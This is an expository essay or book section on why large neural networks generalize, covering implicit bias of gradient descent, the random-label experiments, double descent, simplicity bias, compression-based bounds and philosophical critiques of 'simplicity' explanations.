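A *neural network* computes its output through layers of simple units, and every connection between units has an adjustable number called a *weight*. The *architecture* is the number of units and how they connect. Each setting of the weights gives one hypothesis, so the hypothesis class contains every function the architecture can compute. Large networks have millions or billions of weights, and their hypothesis classes are so rich that VC bounds are useless. Yet the trained networks predict new cases well. Researchers call this the *generalization puzzle*.

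### Where the inductive bias comes from

A user of empirical risk minimization (ERM) states most of the bias by choosing a class. But a large network's class excludes very little, and many settings of the weights fit the sample perfectly. The setting the learner gets depends on the training procedure. The usual procedure, *stochastic gradient descent*, starts from random weights and repeatedly adjusts them slightly to reduce the error on a few examples. *The Relativity of Induction* (2020) lists the architecture, the initial weights, the training procedure, when training stops and the measure of error among the sources of a network's bias. In a 2023 lecture, Sterkenburg remarked that a clear separation between model and learning method "seems lost" here.

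A learning procedure can add a bias that nobody stated. Suppose, for example, that a learner predicts a number by computing w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and its only training case has the features (1, 2) and the correct answer 5. Every pair of weights with w₁ + 2w₂ = 5 fits perfectly, including (5, 0), (3, 1) and (1, 2). Gradient descent changes the weights in proportion to the features of the training case, so if it starts from (0, 0), it moves straight towards (1, 2) and stops there. This is the perfect fit with the smallest *norm* (the smallest sum of squared weights). If gradient descent starts from (5, 0), it stays there, because those weights already fit.

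The result also depends on the units of measurement. If someone records the second feature in units ten times as large, the training case becomes (1, 0.2) and the same procedure ends at about (4.8, 0.96). For a new case with the features (1, 0), the prediction rises from 1 to 4.8.

Researchers disagree about how much of the bias of real networks comes from gradient descent. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, cites experiments in which researchers drew random weights until some fit the data. These networks predicted about as well as networks trained by gradient descent. This suggests that much of the bias comes from the architecture, because most of the weight settings that fit the data also predict well.

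Validation still works when nobody can separate the model from the method. If engineers train 100 networks in different ways and compare them on 10,000 fresh pictures, the expected risk of the network that does best is at most 0.015 above the lowest risk among the 100. This justification is model-relative, with a list of training recipes in place of the hypothesis class, but it doesn't explain why any of the recipes works.

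### The random-label experiment

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues trained standard networks on CIFAR-10 after replacing every training label with a random one. CIFAR-10 is a collection of small photographs in ten categories, such as cats and trucks. They left the training settings unchanged. Since the random labels had nothing to do with the pictures, no method could do better on new pictures than chance, or 10 per cent correct.

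The table gives the percentage of correct labels for networks trained without explicit penalties or other aids against overfitting. The first two networks are *convolutional*, meaning they detect the same local patterns everywhere in a picture. The third is *fully connected* and has no such structure.

| Network | True labels, training | True labels, test | Random labels, training | Random labels, test |
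|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception (small version) | 100 | 85.75 | 100 | 9.78 |
| AlexNet (small version) | 100 | 76.07 | 99.82 | 9.86 |
| Fully connected, three hidden layers | 100 | 52.39 | 100 | 10.48 |

The networks also fitted pictures made of random pixels. On the larger ImageNet collection, a network learned 95.20 per cent of about a million labels chosen at random from 1,000 categories.

These results rule out an explanation by uniform convergence. For a given class and sample size, the error term is the same for every source. On random labels, Inception had an empirical error of 0 and a test error of 0.90. The error term must therefore be about 0.9 or more, unless the sample was very unlikely. The bound for the true labels is then also about 0.9, the error rate of random guessing.

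Counting only the hypotheses that training can reach doesn't help, since training reached the ones that fit random labels. Zhang and colleagues also proved that a two-layer network with 2n + d weights can produce any labels on n cases with d features each. For 50,000 pictures of 3,072 numbers each, such a network needs about 103,000 weights, and their Inception network had 1,649,402.

Explicit penalties don't explain why these networks generalise either. With a penalty on large weights and randomly cropped training pictures, Inception's test accuracy rose only from 85.75 to 89.05 per cent. The architecture made a much larger difference, although all three networks fitted the true labels perfectly. But penalties did sometimes limit what a network could fit. AlexNet failed to learn the random labels with the penalty on large weights.

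### Harmless interpolation and double descent

A hypothesis *interpolates* if it fits every training label, including the wrong ones. Interpolation can be harmless, even though it seems bound to cause overfitting. Suppose the conservation group's line mislabels 28 of its 200 pictures. The group keeps the line but draws a disc of radius 0.001 around each of those 28 points and reverses the label inside it. The new hypothesis has an empirical error of 0. If pictures are spread evenly over the square, its true risk differs from the line's by less than 0.0001, because the discs cover so little of the square.

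Peter Bartlett and colleagues found a similar division in some mathematical models of interpolation, as *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* recounts. In these models, the learned function is the sum of a simple part that predicts and a "spiky" part that fits the noise, and the gap between empirical error and true risk does not shrink with more data. If even the best hypothesis mislabels 14 per cent of new pictures, an interpolating hypothesis has a gap of at least 0.14 on any sample.

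Among networks that fit the whole sample, larger ones can also predict better than smaller ones. In 2019, Mikhail Belkin and colleagues described a pattern they called *double descent*. As a model class grows, test error first falls and then rises, as the usual account of overfitting predicts. It peaks around the point where the class is just rich enough to fit the whole sample, then falls again, sometimes below its earlier minimum. Wilson traces the observation back to at least 1989. In the experiments of *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks* (2018), the network that predicted best had around 10,000 times as many weights as the smallest one that could fit the data.

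The example with two weights suggests a reason. With only the first feature, the one perfect fit has a weight of 5 and a norm of 25. With both features, the smallest norm of a perfect fit is 5, and a third feature with the value 2 would reduce it to about 2.8. So a richer class can contain a perfect fit that is "simpler" in the sense of having smaller weights. Belkin accordingly proposed choosing the smoothest function that fits the data perfectly, which he called a very pure form of Occam's razor. But a smaller norm lowers the true risk only if the right answers follow from small weights on the chosen features.

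### Whether networks favour simple functions

Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam’s razor*, measured such a preference directly. They used functions that label each seven-bit string 0 or 1. There are 128 strings, so there are 2¹²⁸ functions, few enough to study how a network's preference is distributed over them.

They wrote each function as a string of its 128 labels in a fixed order and measured its complexity with a *Lempel–Ziv* measure, which uses the same idea as common file compression and gives a low value to strings with many repeated patterns. The measure is a computable stand-in for Kolmogorov complexity, and it depends on the chosen order of the inputs.

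They then set the weights of a ten-layer, fully connected network at random 100 million times and recorded which function it computed each time. Simple functions came up far more often than complex ones. To test whether this bias mattered, they varied it by changing the range from which they drew the initial weights. A wider range weakens the preference for simple functions in networks with their type of unit. They trained some networks with a strong bias and others with a weak one on 64 of the 128 inputs until the networks made no mistakes, then tested them on the other 64.

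On simple targets, the strongly biased network made far fewer mistakes than the other network. Its advantage shrank as the targets became more complex, and both networks did poorly on very complex ones. A learner that picked at random among the 2⁶⁴ functions that fit the training labels did no better than chance.

The weakly biased network still produced the simplest functions about 10²⁵ times as often as the average function. That is a strong bias by ordinary standards, but it wasn't enough to offset the greater number of complex functions, since the number of functions with complexity K grows roughly like 2ᴷ. If each function has a probability proportional to 2⁻ᴷ, the two effects cancel and every level of complexity is about equally probable overall. This case resembles the strongly biased network. If each function instead has a probability proportional to 2^(−0.9K), complexity 120 is about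 1,000 times as probable overall as complexity 20.

Mingard and colleagues also predicted roughly which complexities training would produce. A function that is wrong on a share ε of all inputs fits m random examples with probability about (1 − ε)ᵐ, which is about 1 in 850 for ε = 0.1 and m = 64. They multiplied this probability by the preference measured before training, and the result matched the complexities of the networks trained by gradient descent well. This match makes it less likely that the wider initial weights hurt performance only by disrupting training.

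In another test, they discarded every function above a chosen level of complexity. As they raised this limit above the target's complexity, the unbiased learner's error grew steadily, while the strongly biased network's error hardly changed. A sufficiently strong preference for simple functions can therefore have the same effect as restricting the class of functions.

This is good evidence about why small networks succeed on simple targets, but the evidence for real images is less direct. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, more widely spread initial weights again led to worse predictions, but the calculation that matched preferences to outcomes was not feasible. Mingard and colleagues also claim only to explain why networks generalize at all, not why some generalize better than others. In the random-label study, the fully connected network reached 52 per cent accuracy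 on the true labels, and Inception reached nearly 86. A general preference for simplicity might explain how the fully connected network beat chance, but explaining Inception's higher accuracy seems to require the convolutional architecture's specific assumptions about pictures.

In the experiment, the preference for simplicity helped only when the target was simple by the same measure, so the result doesn't support a general norm to prefer simplicity. Averaged over all 2¹²⁸ targets, the biased and unbiased learners do equally badly, as the no-free-lunch theorems imply.

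### Bounds based on compressibility

Structural risk minimization (SRM) with one hypothesis in each subclass avoids the capacity of the whole class. If P(h) is the weight that the user gives h in advance, then with probability at least 1 − δ it holds for every h at once that

L_D(h) ≤ L_S(h) + √( (ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / (2m) ).

The training procedure doesn't have to use these prior weights, so engineers can train a network however they like and calculate the bound afterwards. If they choose a compression method in advance and it stores the network in C bits, ln(1/P(h)) is at most about C ln 2 + 2 ln C.

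*PAC-Bayes* bounds extend this to a hypothesis drawn at random from a distribution Q, which may depend on the data. In a standard version, the average risk under Q is at most the average empirical error under Q plus

√( (KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√m/δ)) / (2m) ),

where KL(Q‖P) is the average of ln(Q(h)/P(h)) under Q. If Q divides its probability evenly among 1,000 hypotheses with equal prior weight, this term is smaller by ln 1,000, or about 10 bits, than the term for a single one of them. The saving is much larger for a network if many small changes to its weights make almost no difference to its output.

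The first bound distinguishes true labels from random ones, which the VC bound could not do. Anyone who has the pictures and a network that fits their labels can recover the labels. Fifty thousand random labels in ten categories contain about 166,000 bits, so a network that fits them almost always takes about that many bits or more to store. The penalty is then at least 1.07, and the bound is useless, as it should be. A network that fits real labels might take far fewer bits to store.

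Useful bounds require extreme compression, though. The Inception network takes up about 53 million bits at 32 bits per weight, and its penalty with 50,000 pictures is about 19. To reduce the penalty to 0.1, the network would have to be compressed to about 1,400 bits, less than two lines of text. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) notes that many PAC-Bayes bounds are still useless for large language models, and that priors informed by data can make them tighter. For example, an engineer can use part of the sample to choose the prior and calculate the bound on the rest.

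In 2022, Sanae Lotfi and colleagues obtained one of the best compression bounds for images, which Wilson cites. With at least 95 per cent confidence, a network with millions of weights mislabels at most 16.6 per cent of new CIFAR-10 pictures. A simple test can give a tighter limit, since a network that mislabels 11 per cent of 10,000 fresh pictures has a true risk of at most 12.2 per cent at the same confidence. The compression bound is therefore more interesting as an explanation than as a way to certify a finished network.

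*Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) derives generalization bounds for language models. The bounds become tighter as models grow, if the training data grows in proportion. Larger models lose less accuracy when their weights are rounded, so they can use fewer bits per weight.

*Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) improved on this by recording how a network learned instead of storing its weights. A "student" network generates numbered samples of text, and a "teacher" network trained on real data determines which sample the student trains on next. The code records only the number of each chosen sample. Anyone with the same starting network and random seed can use these numbers to repeat the training and recover the student. When the two networks nearly agree, each choice takes few bits, so the length of the code reflects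 what the student learned rather than how many weights it has.

This takes about 1 bit per weight for models with the most efficient ratio of size to training data, compared with about 4 bits for good rounding methods. Cutting the code to a quarter of its length halves the penalty in the square-root formula. Qiu and colleagues report the tightest bounds so far for models with billions of weights. They also find that, among models that predict equally well, larger ones compress to smaller sizes.

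The choice of prior determines what such a bound is relative to. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) considers language models that are trained further after learning from text. Its prior favours compressible changes to the existing network, so only the changes count towards the penalty. This is legitimate because the existing network was fixed before the new data arrived, but the bound takes as given everything the network had already learned.

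### Soft preferences in a rich class

Wilson uses such results to argue that "understanding deep learning does not require rethinking generalization". He recommends combining a very flexible hypothesis class with a *soft inductive bias*, which favors some hypotheses without excluding the others.

His main example is a polynomial with a penalty that grows with the degree of each term. If the penalty doubles with each degree, a coefficient of 1 adds a penalty of 2 on x and 32,768 on x¹⁵, so the learner uses high powers only when they are needed to fit the data. In his simulations, a polynomial of degree 15 with this kind of penalty did at least as well as both a quadratic and an ordinary polynomial of degree 15, for simple and complicated curves and at all sample sizes. Similar polynomials can fit pure noise, so the ability to fit random labels isn't unique to neural networks.

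To explain why the same preference works for so many tasks, Wilson relies on work by Micah Goldblum and colleagues. They found that neural networks, especially large ones, tend towards functions of low Kolmogorov complexity, and that real data also tend to have low complexity. If both findings hold for a task, a network can find a compressible hypothesis that fits the data, and the bound then limits that hypothesis's true risk.

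This is a plausible explanation of past success, but only a conditional justification, because the bound doesn't guarantee that a compressible hypothesis will fit the next data set, or that training will find it. The theorem also doesn't favour simplicity as such, because the penalties depend on the code the user chooses.

Sterkenburg, Daniel Herrmann and Jan-Willem Romeijn make this criticism in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*. They argue that classical theory proves a connection between simple classes and small gaps between empirical error and true risk, while the new accounts use "simplicity" for a property of individual hypotheses, such as a small norm or a short description. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn know of no comparable theorem for such properties, and think that calling them simplicity makes a substantial assumption about the data look like a familiar principle. They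 say that compression bounds don't provide the missing connection, because these bounds are tight only if the hypotheses that fit the data are compressible under the chosen prior. Lotfi and colleagues justify this assumption by pointing to the large amount of structure in real data sets.

The criticism is right about the assumption, but the contrast with classical theory seems overstated. SRM's bound is also small only if an early subclass happens to contain a hypothesis that fits well. Both bounds hold for every source, but whether they are small depends on the data. They also work for the same reason, since a hypothesis with a short code belongs to a small set that the user chose in advance.

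### Which data suit the preference

If the preference works because the data are simple, their simplicity should have an explanation. One possible explanation is that the world is simple. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* objects that this is a strong metaphysical claim, and that using the success of machine learning as evidence for it would reverse the explanation. Another is that people collect and organize data in ways that leave simple patterns in them. This may be true of curated photo collections, but it is less plausible for text gathered from the internet.

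A more modest approach is to look for the relevant structure in one domain at a time. Robert Batterman and James Woodward argue that natural images have specific statistical regularities, including patterns that recur at different scales, and that deep networks are well suited to finding them. It isn't clear that "simplicity" is the right name for these regularities. This kind of explanation fits the local view of induction because it replaces a general principle with facts about images that researchers can check.

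It also leads us to expect failures elsewhere. Damien Teney and colleagues argue in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) that the preference for simplicity is not always useful. They found that networks built from a common type of unit were nearly ideal for classifying images but less suitable for other tasks, such as learning from tables of data.

Simple hypotheses can also mislead in domains where they predict well at first. *A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* recommends distrusting simple solutions to problems that have long been hard to solve, because such solutions often rely on superficial features of the training data. Suppose most of the group's sea bass pictures come from a camera that prints the date in one corner. The rule "sea bass if there is a date" is short, fits the sample well and passes validation on more pictures from the same cameras, but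 it fails when the group replaces that camera. A stronger preference for short rules would have made the network more likely to adopt it.
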